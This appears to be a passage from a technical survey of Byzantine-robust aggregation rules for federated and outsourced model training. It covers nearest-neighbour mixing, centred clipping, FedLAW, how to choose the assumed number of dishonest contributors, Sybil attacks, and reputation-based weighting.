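κ affects how close the model can get to a good solution. Allouah and colleagues consider honest contributors who compute gradients on all their data, and bound the average of those gradients at the model the server finally picks. Its squared size is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds, where G² measures how much the honest gradients differ because the contributors hold different data. If the honest contributors all hold the same data, G is zero and the model can keep improving. Otherwise some error may remain however long training lasts, and a lower κ lowers the upper bound on that error.

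### Nearest-neighbour mixing

For Krum and both medians, κ can't fall below one-third, however small the dishonest share is. Suppose 50 honest contributors send −1, 50 send +1, and one dishonest contributor sends +1. The honest average is 0, but +1 has a majority, so all three rules return +1, an error as large as the honest spread.

Nearest-neighbour mixing fixes this by processing the updates before the server applies one of the usual rules. The server replaces each update x_i with the average of the n − f̂ updates nearest to it, counting x_i itself:

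y_i = (sum of the n − f̂ updates nearest to x_i) / (n − f̂)

With the 101 contributors, every mixed value is either 0 or 0.02, so the median is now almost right. In the example with seven updates, the five nearest to any honest update are the five honest ones, which average 1.0. The five nearest to a 10 are both 10s, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which average 4.66. After mixing, the server has five values of 1.0 and two of 4.66, and the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all return exactly 1.0. In effect, mixing gives equal weight to each honest contributor's neighbours and none to distant updates. The next rule then handles the liars' mixed values.

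If a rule has coefficient κ, Allouah and colleagues prove that adding mixing gives a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

For 100 contributors, five of them dishonest, this lowers the limit for Krum from 6.3 to 3.1 and for the medians from 4.5 to 2.3. The improvement grows as the dishonest share falls. For seven contributors, two of them dishonest, the formula gives 35 for Krum, worse than the 10 without mixing, so the theory doesn't justify mixing here, even though mixing happens to give a perfect answer. In theory, mixing isn't necessary for the trimmed mean either, since its κ already shrinks in proportion to the lower limit.

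In experiments, mixing helped the trimmed mean anyway. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 contributors, four of them dishonest, and divided the digits very unevenly among them. They tried five attacks and recorded each rule's lowest accuracy. Mixing raised this figure from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean, from 19% to 75% for the coordinate-wise median, from 58% to 75% for the geometric median, and from 10%, no better than guessing, to 70% for Krum. Training without any attack reached 98%. Under one attack, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%. But an outsourcer can't choose its attacker, so the lowest accuracy probably matters most.

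The server must compare every pair of updates, so the computation grows with the square of the number of contributors, as with Krum. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) still uses the same definition of robustness, and combines Krum with mixing to get within a constant factor of the best possible κ.

### When the honest updates are the outliers

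Rules that favour updates near the middle can fail even when every contributor is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which about half the examples showed one digit, a quarter a second digit, an eighth a third, and so on. They shuffled the examples among 16 honest contributors, each of which used one example per step. Most of the gradients in each step came from the two most common digits. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, the server treated gradients from the other eight digits as outliers, so the model learned only two digits and reached about 75% accuracy. The trimmed mean didn't have this problem.

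Their own rule, centred clipping, doesn't discard any update. The server starts from a reference point v, normally the result of the previous round, and computes

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (x_i − v) × min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

An update within distance τ of the reference counts in full. The server shortens any larger difference to length τ, so beyond that point an update's weight falls with distance. Suppose the reference is the previous result, 1.0, and τ is 0.5. All the honest updates in the example count in full, and their differences from 1.0 cancel out. Each 10 differs from the reference by 9, which the server shortens to 0.5, so it gets one-eighteenth of the weight of an honest update. The new result is 1.0 + (0.5 + 0.5)/7, or about 1.14. This is slightly worse than the median here, but a rare honest update would still have some influence.

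The computation grows only in proportion to the number of contributors. The proven guarantee is much weaker than the rule's performance suggests. It holds only when at most 10% of contributors are dishonest, and its limit on the squared error includes a factor of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to reduce. The result therefore shows how the error depends on the share of dishonest contributors, but it isn't precise enough to predict the actual error.

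### Small deviations that build up

All these rules let through lies that fall within the spread of honest values. If the two liars in the example send 1.2 instead of 10, the median and the trimmed mean are both still 1.1, so the liars have the same effect on the result but now look honest. An attacker who knows the rule can choose such values deliberately.

An error of 0.1 in one round is harmless, but the liars can push in the same direction every round. Suppose the parameter has reached its best value and the honest gradients are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If two liars send 0.2, the median becomes 0.1 and the parameter moves away from its best value. It keeps moving until the honest gradients have shifted by about −0.1, which brings the median back to 0, and more training won't return it to its best value.

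Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule that considers each round in isolation can avoid this. For any such method there is a training problem on which the remaining error is at least of the order of

δσ²/μ

where δ is the dishonest share, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The flatter the loss, the weaker the force pulling the parameters back, and the larger the error. The result covers the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum.

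Memory helps because honest noise changes from round to round, while a persistent push does not. Each contributor sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of its latest gradient g_t:

m_t = (1 − β)g_t + βm_(t−1)

With β = 0.9, this averages roughly the last ten gradients and cuts the variance of the noise in honest updates to about a tenth. Honest updates that varied by ±0.2 now vary by about ±0.06. A dishonest contributor who still adds 0.2 every round now stands out, and one who wants to stay hidden can add only about a third as much as before.

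Combining momentum with centred clipping, or with another rule that meets a similar standard, lets the error fall towards zero as training continues, provided the honest contributors draw their examples from the same source. Dishonest contributors can still slow training, because the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/n + δ, where n is the number of contributors and δ is the fraction who are dishonest. With 25 contributors, this sum is 0.04 if all are honest and 0.24 if five are dishonest, so training could take about six times as long.

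Karimireddy and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on small photographs with 25 contributors, of whom five were dishonest in three of the attacks and 11 in the fourth. Both shares are well above the 10% that the theory covers. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every case. Under an attack designed to stay within the spread of honest updates, it did almost as well as training with no attackers.

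The method depends on the same contributors being dishonest throughout. If the attacker could corrupt a different set each round, or return under new names, memory of past rounds would not help, and the lower limit above would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance.

### Learning the weights during training

A server can also treat the weights as something to learn along with the model. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, do this with a method called FedLAW. They choose the model w and the weights a_1, …, a_n together, to minimise

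Σ a_i L_i(w)

where L_i is the loss on client i's data. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap t, and at most s of them may be above zero. If the server sets s = n − f̂ and t = 1/(n − f̂), it must exclude exactly f̂ clients and weight the others equally. A higher cap allows unequal weights, which could help when excluding some clients leaves too few examples of a particular kind.

Taken literally, the objective would reward any client that reports a low loss. FedLAW therefore evaluates a set of weights by the losses after the training step those weights would produce. A group of clients scores well if its combined step lowers its members' losses. Each round has five steps.

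1. The server sends out the model, and each client returns its gradient g_i.
2. The server takes a trial step using the current weights and sends out the trial model.
3. Each client returns its loss L̃_i and a new gradient, both measured at the trial model.
4. The server computes a score for each client, keeps the s highest and adjusts them to satisfy the cap and add up to 1. These are the new weights.
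5. The server goes back to the original model and applies the original gradients with the new weights.

The score in step 4 is

h_i = a_i + ηβ(g_i · g̃) − βL̃_i

where g̃ is the weighted average of the new gradients, η is the learning rate and β here controls how fast the weights change. The product g_i · g̃ is positive if the client's original gradient points the same way as the group's new one. This helps against a client that reverses its gradient but reports an ordinary loss, which a score based only on losses would be slow to catch.

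The score favours large gradients as well as well-aligned ones. In the example, as long as the trial step doesn't overshoot, both 10s point the right way and would get about ten times the alignment bonus of an honest update. The guarantee therefore assumes that no dishonest gradient is larger than the largest honest one, which the server can try to enforce by clipping. If all the losses are equal, a server that clips the 10s to 1.2 and keeps five clients with equal weights will keep both dishonest ones and drop 0.8 and 0.9. The result is 1.14, about the same as with the simpler rules.

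Under this and several other assumptions, Parsa and colleagues prove that if n is at least 2f + 2, the expected combined gradient stays within a certain distance of the honest average with high probability. They also prove that training settles near a good solution, with an error that depends on the bias and noise still present in the combined gradient. The distance from the honest average can be large, because one of its terms is 2f/√(n − f) times the typical difference between honest clients' expected gradients. With 200 clients, 80 of them dishonest, that term alone is nearly 15 times the difference. For the same numbers of clients, the trimmed mean's proven κ limits its error to six times the spread of the honest updates. The two bounds measure spread differently, but the theory gives little reason to prefer FedLAW.

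The experiments are more encouraging. Parsa and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and small photographs with 200 clients, 10% to 40% of them malicious. The five attacks were false labels, reversed gradients, a backdoor, a combined attack, and deviations small enough to fall within the normal variation among honest updates. On the photographs, with 40% of clients using false labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative. With 40% reversing their gradients and the data divided more unevenly, it reached 59.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best alternative. On the digits, it led by 3.6 percentage points when clients reversed their gradients. It only matched the best alternatives against the small deviations. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds.

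Each round of FedLAW requires two exchanges with the clients, but Parsa and colleagues report that it was also more accurate for the same total number of exchanges. Their comparison included Krum, the medians, the trimmed mean and centred clipping, but not nearest-neighbour mixing, which had produced large gains on unevenly divided data two years earlier. They judged the defences mainly by test accuracy and by how well FedLAW identified malicious clients. As with BadNets, test accuracy is a poor measure of whether the backdoor attack worked.

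## Choosing how many contributors to assume dishonest

Most of these rules require the outsourcer to first choose f̂, a guess at f, the true number of dishonest contributors. In the trimmed mean, f̂ determines how many values to drop. In Krum, it determines how many neighbours to count.

### Why one half is the limit

Suppose ten contributors propose a change to one parameter, and five send 0 while the other five send 1. The right answer is 0 if the first five are honest and 1 if the other five are. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it gives the same output, which must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. If the second group sends a million instead of 1, that error is at least half a million. The honest contributors agree perfectly in both cases, so their variance is zero, and no finite κ (the coefficient that limits a rule's squared error to a multiple of the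 honest variance) can bound the error. Chen and colleagues, who combined Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing, cite a general 2021 proof of this limit and assume throughout that f is less than n/2.

The argument applies to a server that can only compare updates with one another. A server that can recompute an update, or test it on data it trusts, has another way to decide between conflicting updates.

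*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) describes a method that tolerates any share of faulty machines below one half, even if different machines are faulty in each round. But the error grows long before the share reaches half. For 100 contributors, the lowest possible κ is 0.125 with 10 dishonest, 0.75 with 30, 4.5 with 45 and 24.5 with 49, even if the outsourcer knows exactly how many are dishonest.

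### What a wrong guess costs

People who outsource training rarely know exactly how many contributors, f, are dishonest. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when a rule designed for f̂ dishonest contributors is used when there are actually f.

Guessing too low can be disastrous. In the example with seven updates (0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 and 10), a server that trims only one value from each end keeps one of the false 10s and gets 2.84 instead of about 1. If the liars send 1,000 instead, it gets about 201. The proof uses the same idea. Let the n − f honest contributors all send 0 and the f dishonest ones all send 1. The honest variance is zero, so a robust rule has to return 0. The trimmed mean removes only f̂ of the 1s and returns

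(f − f̂) / (n − 2f̂)

which is above zero whenever f̂ is too small. The liars can multiply this error by any number they like. The theorem shows that some rules fail in this way, the trimmed mean among them, but not that every rule does.

Guessing too high keeps the protection. A rule with coefficient κ̂ for f̂ dishonest contributors has a coefficient no worse than κ̂ for any smaller number. But Chen and colleagues prove that its coefficient can't be lower than

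f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

With 20 contributors, two of them dishonest, this minimum is 0.125 for f̂ = 2, 0.38 for f̂ = 5 and 1.0 for f̂ = 9.

The reasoning is the same as for the minimum when f is known. Take f̂ = 5 and suppose that 15 of the 20 contributors send 0 and five send 1. A rule designed for five liars must return 0, in case the five who sent 1 are lying. But if the only liars are two of those who sent 0, then 18 contributors are honest, five of them sent 1, and their average is 5/18, or 0.28. The squared error is 0.077 and the honest variance is 0.20, which gives a ratio of 0.38. The error arises because the rule has to ignore honest contributors with unusual data, since they might be lying.

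Krum with mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this minimum, so the formula correctly describes how the best achievable error grows, but it isn't much use for predicting the error itself. For f̂ = f = 2, the factor of 84 gives a limit of 10.5, while the older limit for the trimmed mean is 0.84.

Underestimating the number of dishonest contributors can be much worse than overestimating it. With an overestimate, the minimum stays below 1 even if nobody is dishonest and the outsourcer assumes the largest possible f̂, but there is no such limit with an underestimate.

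### From one round to a trained model

The same pattern holds for a whole training run. To show the effect of an underestimate, Chen and colleagues give every client the loss w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0. The honest clients all step towards 0, while the dishonest ones send values larger than any honest value and raise them every round. A trimmed mean with too low an f̂ keeps some of these values, so w grows without limit from any starting point and at any constant learning rate.

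For the overestimate, the dishonest clients in the proof don't attack at all. With the numbers above, five honest clients have their lowest loss at −1 and thirteen at 0, so the best compromise for all 18 is −0.28. The two dishonest clients behave exactly like honest clients whose lowest loss is at 0. The server now receives 15 identical updates, and a rule designed for five liars has to follow them, so the model settles at 0. In general there are training problems on which either the model never moves, or the squared size of its gradient stays, in the long run, at or above

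f̂G² / (n − f − f̂)

where G² is again the measure of how much the honest clients' gradients differ.

The long-run average also has an upper limit of 90κG². With the factor of 84, this limit can be 7,560 times the lower one, so again only the growth is informative. These results assume that every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients on all its data, that the loss has no abrupt changes in slope, and that G is finite. The results about the loss, rather than its gradient, also assume that the gradient is small only where the loss is close to its minimum, which may not hold for a large neural network. The analysis does not cover backdoors.

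Chen and colleagues also used the trimmed mean to train an image classifier with 16 clients, some of which were dishonest and sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for different guesses of the number of dishonest clients.

| Assumed f̂ | f = 0, similar data | f = 0, very uneven data | f = 4, similar data | f = 4, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
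| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

Assuming one too few dishonest clients (f̂ = 3 when f = 4) ruined the model, while assuming three too many lowered its score by two points on similar data and eleven on very uneven data.

Suppose an outsourcer believes that either nobody is dishonest or four clients are, and it wants the best average accuracy. On similar data, choosing f̂ = 4 over f̂ = 0 loses 2.3 points of accuracy if nobody is dishonest and gains 65.8 if four clients are, so f̂ = 4 is the better choice if the chance of an attack is above about 3%. On very uneven data, it loses 17.1 points or gains 44.6, so the chance has to be above about 28%. An outsourcer whose contributors have similar data should therefore guess high without much worry. With very uneven data, it is worth spending money to find out more about f.

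Some rules are less sensitive than this. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) corrupted 20% of the data and varied the assumed share from 1% to 46%. Most of the estimators gave nearly the same error throughout, and only one got worse when the assumed share was too low. Some of the others use the assumed share only to decide how many points to remove at a time, and keep removing points until the data pass a test for corruption. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the corruption used in the experiment, while the theorem covers the worst an attacker could do.

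### Rules that take no f̂

The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median don't take f̂ as an input, but because they withstand every f below one half, the theorem applies to them as if f̂ were set to the largest such f. With 20 contributors, that is nine. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 9 drops nine values from each end and averages the two in the middle, which is the median. If two of the 20 are dishonest, κ for either median is at least 1.0, eight times the minimum for a rule designed for two. When all 20 are honest, the figures that Chen and colleagues collect give a κ of 0.11 for the trimmed mean with f̂ = 2, 0.82 for the coordinate-wise median and 1 for the geometric median.

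The same reasoning applies to any newer rule that is said not to need f. If the rule protects against every f below one half, it has the same drawbacks as a rule that assumes the largest such f, unless it uses extra information.

*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) shows that a server can choose what share of contributors to assume dishonest if it knows how widely honest values spread. With that knowledge, it can calculate how large a rule's error could be for each assumed share. It then runs the rule on the same updates with several assumed shares. Suppose the results are as follows.

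| Assumed dishonest share | Largest error if the assumption holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The server looks for the smallest share whose result is compatible with the results for all larger shares. Two results are compatible if they differ by no more than the sum of their largest possible errors. The result for 20% passes. The result for 10% differs from it by 1.5, but their largest possible errors add up to only 0.3, so the server uses the 20% result, 1.0. If the true share is on the list, the chosen share can't be larger than it, because the result for the true share always passes. The final error is therefore at most three times what the server could have guaranteed if it had known f. A more demanding version of the calculation lowers the factor to two, and no method can do better.

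However, the server has to know the honest spread. Jain and colleagues show that if both the spread and f are unknown, no method can achieve such a guarantee. Suppose 90 of 100 contributors send 0 and ten send 21. The server cannot tell whether the ten are lying and the honest contributors agree perfectly, which would make the answer 0, or everyone is honest, which would make it 2.1. The same two cases produced the minimum for κ. In federated learning the spread depends on private data, so the server usually has no independent measure of it.

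A good estimate also isn't the same as knowing how good it is. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, consider honest values that follow a bell curve of known width, plus an unknown share ε of arbitrary ones. The median's error is of the order of 1/√n + ε, which is the best possible, and computing it doesn't require ε. But a guaranteed margin of error that doesn't use ε must be of the order of

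1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

even if the server knows that ε is at most 5%. With 10,000 perfectly clean values and ignoring constants, the margin is 0.33 instead of 0.01. Merely suspecting dishonesty is therefore expensive for an outsourcer that has to certify its result. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, found a similar penalty when estimating many parameters at once, and gave evidence that computing the narrowest valid margin is infeasible. In a related model where the width of the bell curve is unknown too, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, proved that the margin can't shrink faster than n^(−1/8), so halving it can take 256 times as many values.

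Parsa and colleagues still assume an upper limit on the number of dishonest clients in FedLAW, which learns its weights during training. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) claim only that an estimate of f is enough, and suggest assuming the maximum, such as five out of 11. Their rule ignores every update beyond a certain distance from the current estimate of the combined update and uses the others in full. With 20 contributors, five to seven of them dishonest, its lowest accuracy on handwritten digits across six attacks was between 92% and 95%, while that of the best competing rule without extra processing fell from 88% to 65%.

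The theory behind that advice is much less comforting. For a dishonest share δ, the proven κ is

4δ / (1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ)))

which is 0.86 for one out of 11 and about 439 for five out of 11. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the error limit rises with f̂. Their rule also needs the honest spread, which they estimate from the typical distance to the median. That doesn't solve the problem that Jain and colleagues identified. If 90 contributors send 0 and ten send 21, the typical distance is zero, and starting from the median the rule discards the ten whether or not they are honest.

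*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to work when the number of malicious clients is unknown and changes from round to round. The server reduces each update to two numbers that capture the largest differences between clients, plots the clients as points, and looks for dense clusters. It decides how close two points must be to count as neighbours by measuring the distance between two clients it knows to be honest.

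Those two clients provide the missing information about how much honest clients differ. So the claim is fair, but instead of guessing f, the server needs at least two clients known to be honest. If the two have similar data, the server may set the distance too short and exclude other honest clients, although a later step is meant to recover some of them. Zhang and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know the aggregation rule, which makes them much weaker than the attackers considered in most of the theory.

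### When only some contributors take part

A federated server usually hears from a small sample of its clients in each round, and a safe total doesn't guarantee a safe sample. Suppose 10% of a large pool are dishonest and the server draws 20 clients at random. On average two are dishonest, but about 4% of rounds contain five or more. For N clients in total, f of them dishonest, the chance that a sample of k contains exactly i dishonest ones is

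C(f, i) × C(N − f, k − i) / C(N, k)

A small risk per round adds up. If each round has probability P of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of W rounds exceeds it is 1 − (1 − P)^W. If the server in this example sets f̂ = 4, at least one of the first 16 rounds will more likely than not exceed the limit, and at least one of the first 100 almost certainly will.

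Maric and Abbas (2026) stress in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* that going over the limit doesn't necessarily ruin the model. The guarantee lapses for that round, and the damage depends on what the dishonest clients send. With f̂ = 4, the trimmed mean averages 12 of the 20 values, so one false value that gets through has a twelfth of the weight and does little harm unless it is very large. Limiting the size of updates helps here too.

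Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients to draw. If the server draws k clients in each of T rounds, it stays within f̂ in every round with probability at least p when f̂/k is between f/N and one half and

k ≥ ln(T / (1 − p)) / D(f̂/k, f/N)

D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

D measures how far the dishonest share the rule can tolerate exceeds the true share. In one experiment, 15 of 150 clients were dishonest, and the goal was to be 99% sure of staying within the limit for 500 rounds. The server drew 26 clients per round and set f̂ to 11, which allowed for up to 42% of the clients in a round being dishonest, compared with 10% of the pool.

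Their condition is cautious, since the exact formula above would have allowed f̂ = 9. Even with the exact formula, sampling forces the outsourcer to overestimate f in nearly every round. In a typical round with three dishonest clients out of 26, the minimum κ is 0.15 for f̂ = 3, 0.64 for f̂ = 9 and 0.92 for f̂ = 11. Larger samples reduce this increase in κ, but the benefit eventually levels off. For 1,000 clients, 20% of them dishonest, Allouah and colleagues calculate that drawing about a fifth of the clients is enough.

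Tripling the number of rounds to 1,500 raises the minimum sample size only from 26 clients to 29. The share of dishonest clients has a much larger effect. Over 500 rounds, the formula gives a minimum of 57 clients when 20% are dishonest and about 600 when 40% are, so a server with 150 clients would have to use all of them in the 40% case. A smaller sample may be enough in practice. When 30 of 150 clients were dishonest, training on handwritten characters failed only if the server sampled fewer than 30 clients.

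Some of the theory avoids this problem through its assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) points out that several methods require each round to have more participants than there are dishonest clients in total. If 1% of 100,000 phones are dishonest, each round needs more than 1,000 phones.

All these calculations assume that the server chooses the sample. If clients take part whenever they are available, attackers can choose their moment. Suppose 10% of clients are dishonest and always take part, while honest clients take part a fifth of the time. The dishonest share of an average round is then

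0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2)

or about 36%. Attackers can also stay away from busy rounds and concentrate on quiet ones. Maric and Abbas recommend a minimum number of participants, such as 2f̂ + 3 for Krum, and waiting for more updates when too few arrive. They also suggest trimming more in small rounds and capping the weight of clients that turn up much more often than honest clients normally do. A cap fails if a client can come back under a new name.

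### Setting f̂ in practice

The outsourcer can't calculate f̂ from the updates alone, so it has to rely on what it knows about the contributors, starting with who controls them. Suppose one company runs six of 20 contributors and the other 14 are independent. To tolerate two dishonest owners, the outsourcer needs f̂ = 7, because one of the two might be the company with six. If a second company ran four, two dishonest owners could control ten of the 20, and no rule based on agreement would be safe. The outsourcer would then have to limit how many contributors one owner can run. The same caution applies to contributors that share a data centre or software.

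Audits of earlier work give some evidence about the share of dishonest contributors. If 10% were dishonest and always cheated, 30 audits of randomly chosen contributors would all pass about 4% of the time. So 30 clean audits suggest that the share is probably below 10%, and 60 that it is probably below 5%. The outsourcer should set f̂ higher than this share multiplied by the number of contributors, because the actual number of dishonest contributors can exceed the average. If each of 100 contributors is independently dishonest with probability 5%, the average is five, but more than ten are dishonest about 1% of the time, so an f̂ of 10 or 11 is more sensible than 5. Clean audits are weaker evidence against a saboteur who behaves well until the job is worth attacking, and this method doesn't work for federated clients.

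Another reason to leave a safety margin is that rules can fail abruptly. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports that a trimmed mean set for 30% dishonest clients failed near that share, and it advises setting the limit above the worst case the operator expects. In the same test, plain averaging also worked until about 20% of clients were dishonest, so the attack must have been fairly mild. The margin could be even more valuable against a stronger attack.

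Counting outliers during training can give a wrong estimate of f. Luo and Gao point out that the dishonest share can't be identified from the data, because nothing restricts what dishonest values look like. A count of outliers would miss the liars who send 1.2 in the seven-update example and would include an honest client with rare data. Zhang and colleagues also consider clients that alternate between honest and malicious rounds to earn trust. A burst of outliers may be a good reason to raise f̂, but a period with few outliers is a poor reason to lower it, because an attacker can wait for f̂ to drop before attacking.

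### When one attacker is many contributors

Every calculation so far treats f as fixed, but in a Sybil attack, the attacker chooses f by registering extra accounts. Suppose a project has 90 honest contributors and 10 dishonest ones, and its aggregation rule tolerates up to 30% dishonest contributors. If registration is free, the attacker can add 80 more accounts, making half of the contributors dishonest. Assuming a higher share doesn't help, since the attacker can just register more accounts. An entry requirement such as powerful hardware doesn't help either, unless the outsourcer can check that each account has its own.

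One response is to look for accounts that behave alike. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes FoolsGold, a rule that targets Sybil attacks by looking for similar updates. This could catch an attacker who carelessly copies updates across accounts. But an attacker can make its accounts differ, and honest clients with similar data may send similar updates.

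Charging for each account at least makes the attack cost money. If joining costs $50 and there are 90 honest contributors, an attacker must spend $4,500 to control half of the accounts. This cost is proportional to the number of honest contributors, so small projects are the cheapest to take over. A deposit that the outsourcer returns after honest work deters attackers at less expense to everyone else, if the outsourcer can detect enough dishonest work to confiscate some deposits.

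The outsourcer can also weight each contributor by its deposit, or stake, instead of counting accounts. An attacker that holds 10% of the total stake then has 10% of the weight, whether it uses one account or a thousand, and the limit of one half applies to stake. The geometric median can use these weights directly, but the usual trimmed mean and Krum treat all updates equally, so they need a weighted version or a server that samples contributors in proportion to their stake. The disadvantage is that influence depends on wealth, so a rich saboteur can buy it, while an honest hospital with rare data but a small deposit has little.

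Counting contributors becomes meaningful again if the outsourcer verifies identities, accepts one account per person or organisation, and treats companies with the same owner as one. This suits a group of hospitals or banks better than an open project whose participants want to stay anonymous. It also stops an attacker only from adding fake clients, not from taking over honest ones. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) distinguishes these two attacks, and its own defence still assumes an honest majority. A phone infected with malware passes the identity check because it belongs to the registered user. For a large federated system, f̂ therefore also has to allow for how many devices an attacker could take over through a single security flaw.

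## Weighting by track record and by tests on trusted data

Setting f̂ protects the outsourcer against a certain number of liars, whoever they are. The outsourcer often also has evidence about individual contributors. Some have passed dozens of audits while others are new, and the outsourcer may be able to test what they send on its own data. This evidence can justify giving one contributor more weight than several others combined.

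### Weights for known reliability

Suppose several auditors examine a training run and each reports that it was sound or faulty. Auditor i is right with probability p_i, the auditors make their mistakes independently, and beforehand the outsourcer considers both verdicts equally likely. An auditor says "sound" with probability p_i if the run is sound and 1 − p_i if it is faulty. Hearing "sound" therefore multiplies the odds that the run is sound by p_i/(1 − p_i), and hearing "faulty" divides them by the same number. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which gives each auditor's vote the weight

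w_i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i))

The outsourcer adds up the weights on each side and accepts the heavier one. Under these assumptions, no other rule is right more often.

An auditor who is right 90% of the time has a weight of log 9, or 2.20. Two others who are right 60% of the time each have a weight of log 1.5, or 0.41. If the first says "sound" and the other two say "faulty", "sound" wins by 2.20 to 0.81. The odds in favor of "sound" are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or four to one. A simple majority would choose "faulty". Over many runs, the simple majority would be right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90%, because the weighted vote always follows the best auditor. The 60% auditors could outvote the best one only if there were at least six of them.

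An auditor that is right half the time gets zero weight, and one that does worse gets a negative weight, because the opposite of its verdict is more likely to be true. Negative weights suit a chip with a consistent fault, but a liar can start telling the truth once the outsourcer reverses its votes, so it is safer to replace negative weights with zero. A perfect record gives p = 1 and therefore infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that 20 correct verdicts out of 20 count as 21 out of 22 and earn a weight of 3.04.

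Updates are numbers, so they can be combined in a weighted average. If contributors make independent errors that average out to zero, the best weights are proportional to 1/variance, so a contributor whose errors are typically twice as large as another's gets a quarter of the weight. A dishonest contributor's errors may not average out to zero, so these weights suit honest noise better than sabotage.

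### Estimating reliability from agreement

The outsourcer usually has to estimate each auditor's reliability. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to do this even when nobody learns the right answers. Their method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's. It estimates each auditor's reliability from how often the auditor matches those answers, uses these estimates to improve the answers, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. It also handles questions with more than two possible answers and auditors who err more often in one direction.

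With three auditors and yes-or-no questions, a little algebra shows why agreement is enough. Let a_ij be the share of questions on which auditors i and j agree, which happens when both are right or both are wrong. If x_i stands for 2p_i − 1, then 2a_ij − 1 = x_i x_j. The three pairs give three equations, and solving them gives

x_1² = (2a_12 − 1)(2a_13 − 1) / (2a_23 − 1)

The 90% auditor agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. That makes x_1² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so x_1 is 0.8 and p_1 is 0.9, the correct value. The calculation needs a lot of questions, though. With 1,000, chance typically moves the 52% by about 1.6 points, and it is only 2 points above 50%.

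The square root could also be −0.8, because the agreement rates would be the same if every auditor were wrong as often as it is now right. The outsourcer therefore has to assume that auditors generally do better than chance. It also has to assume that they make their mistakes independently, and colluders can break both assumptions.

Suppose the two weaker auditors share one answer, which is still right 60% of the time. They now agree with each other on every question and with the good auditor on 58%, as before. The same equations then estimate the colluders' accuracy at 100% and the good auditor's at 58%. The outsourcer would follow the colluders and be right 60% of the time instead of 90%.

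Scorers can produce false agreement without conspiring. Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency for work on AI, relies on validators to score that work. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes validators copying one another's published scores instead of testing anything themselves. Its remedy is to have validators commit to their scores and reveal them later. This stops copying, but colluders can still agree on their scores in private.

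Scorers may also collude with the people they score. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) simulated evaluators who inflated their scores in a network that pays for language models' answers. Payments rose without a matching rise in quality. Combining the scores with a median or trimmed mean helped while most evaluators were honest, but both methods could fail if enough evaluators were dishonest. Scoring contributors instead of counting them therefore doesn't remove the limit of one half if the scorers are untrusted and can check their scores only against one another's.

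### A good record built up before an attack

Even a perfectly measured record describes only past behavior. A contributor that passes 99 checks out of 100 gets a weight of about 3.9, more than an auditor who is right 90% of the time. It can then submit one false result that carries that full weight. A lazy contributor gains little from this plan, since it must do nearly all the work first, but a saboteur may be willing to do 100 rounds of honest work for the chance to do harm.

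Forgetting old results limits how long a contributor can live off its reputation. For example, the outsourcer can keep a running score

r ← γr + (1 − γ)c

where c is +1 for a check passed and −1 for one failed. With γ = 0.9, a contributor with a perfect score falls below zero after seven failures in a row, and with γ = 0.99 after 69. But a short memory also measures reliability less precisely, so an honest contributor can lose its place through bad luck. And however short the memory, the first bad update arrives with the full weight of the good record. The outsourcer can cap the weight that any record earns, or test every update when it arrives.

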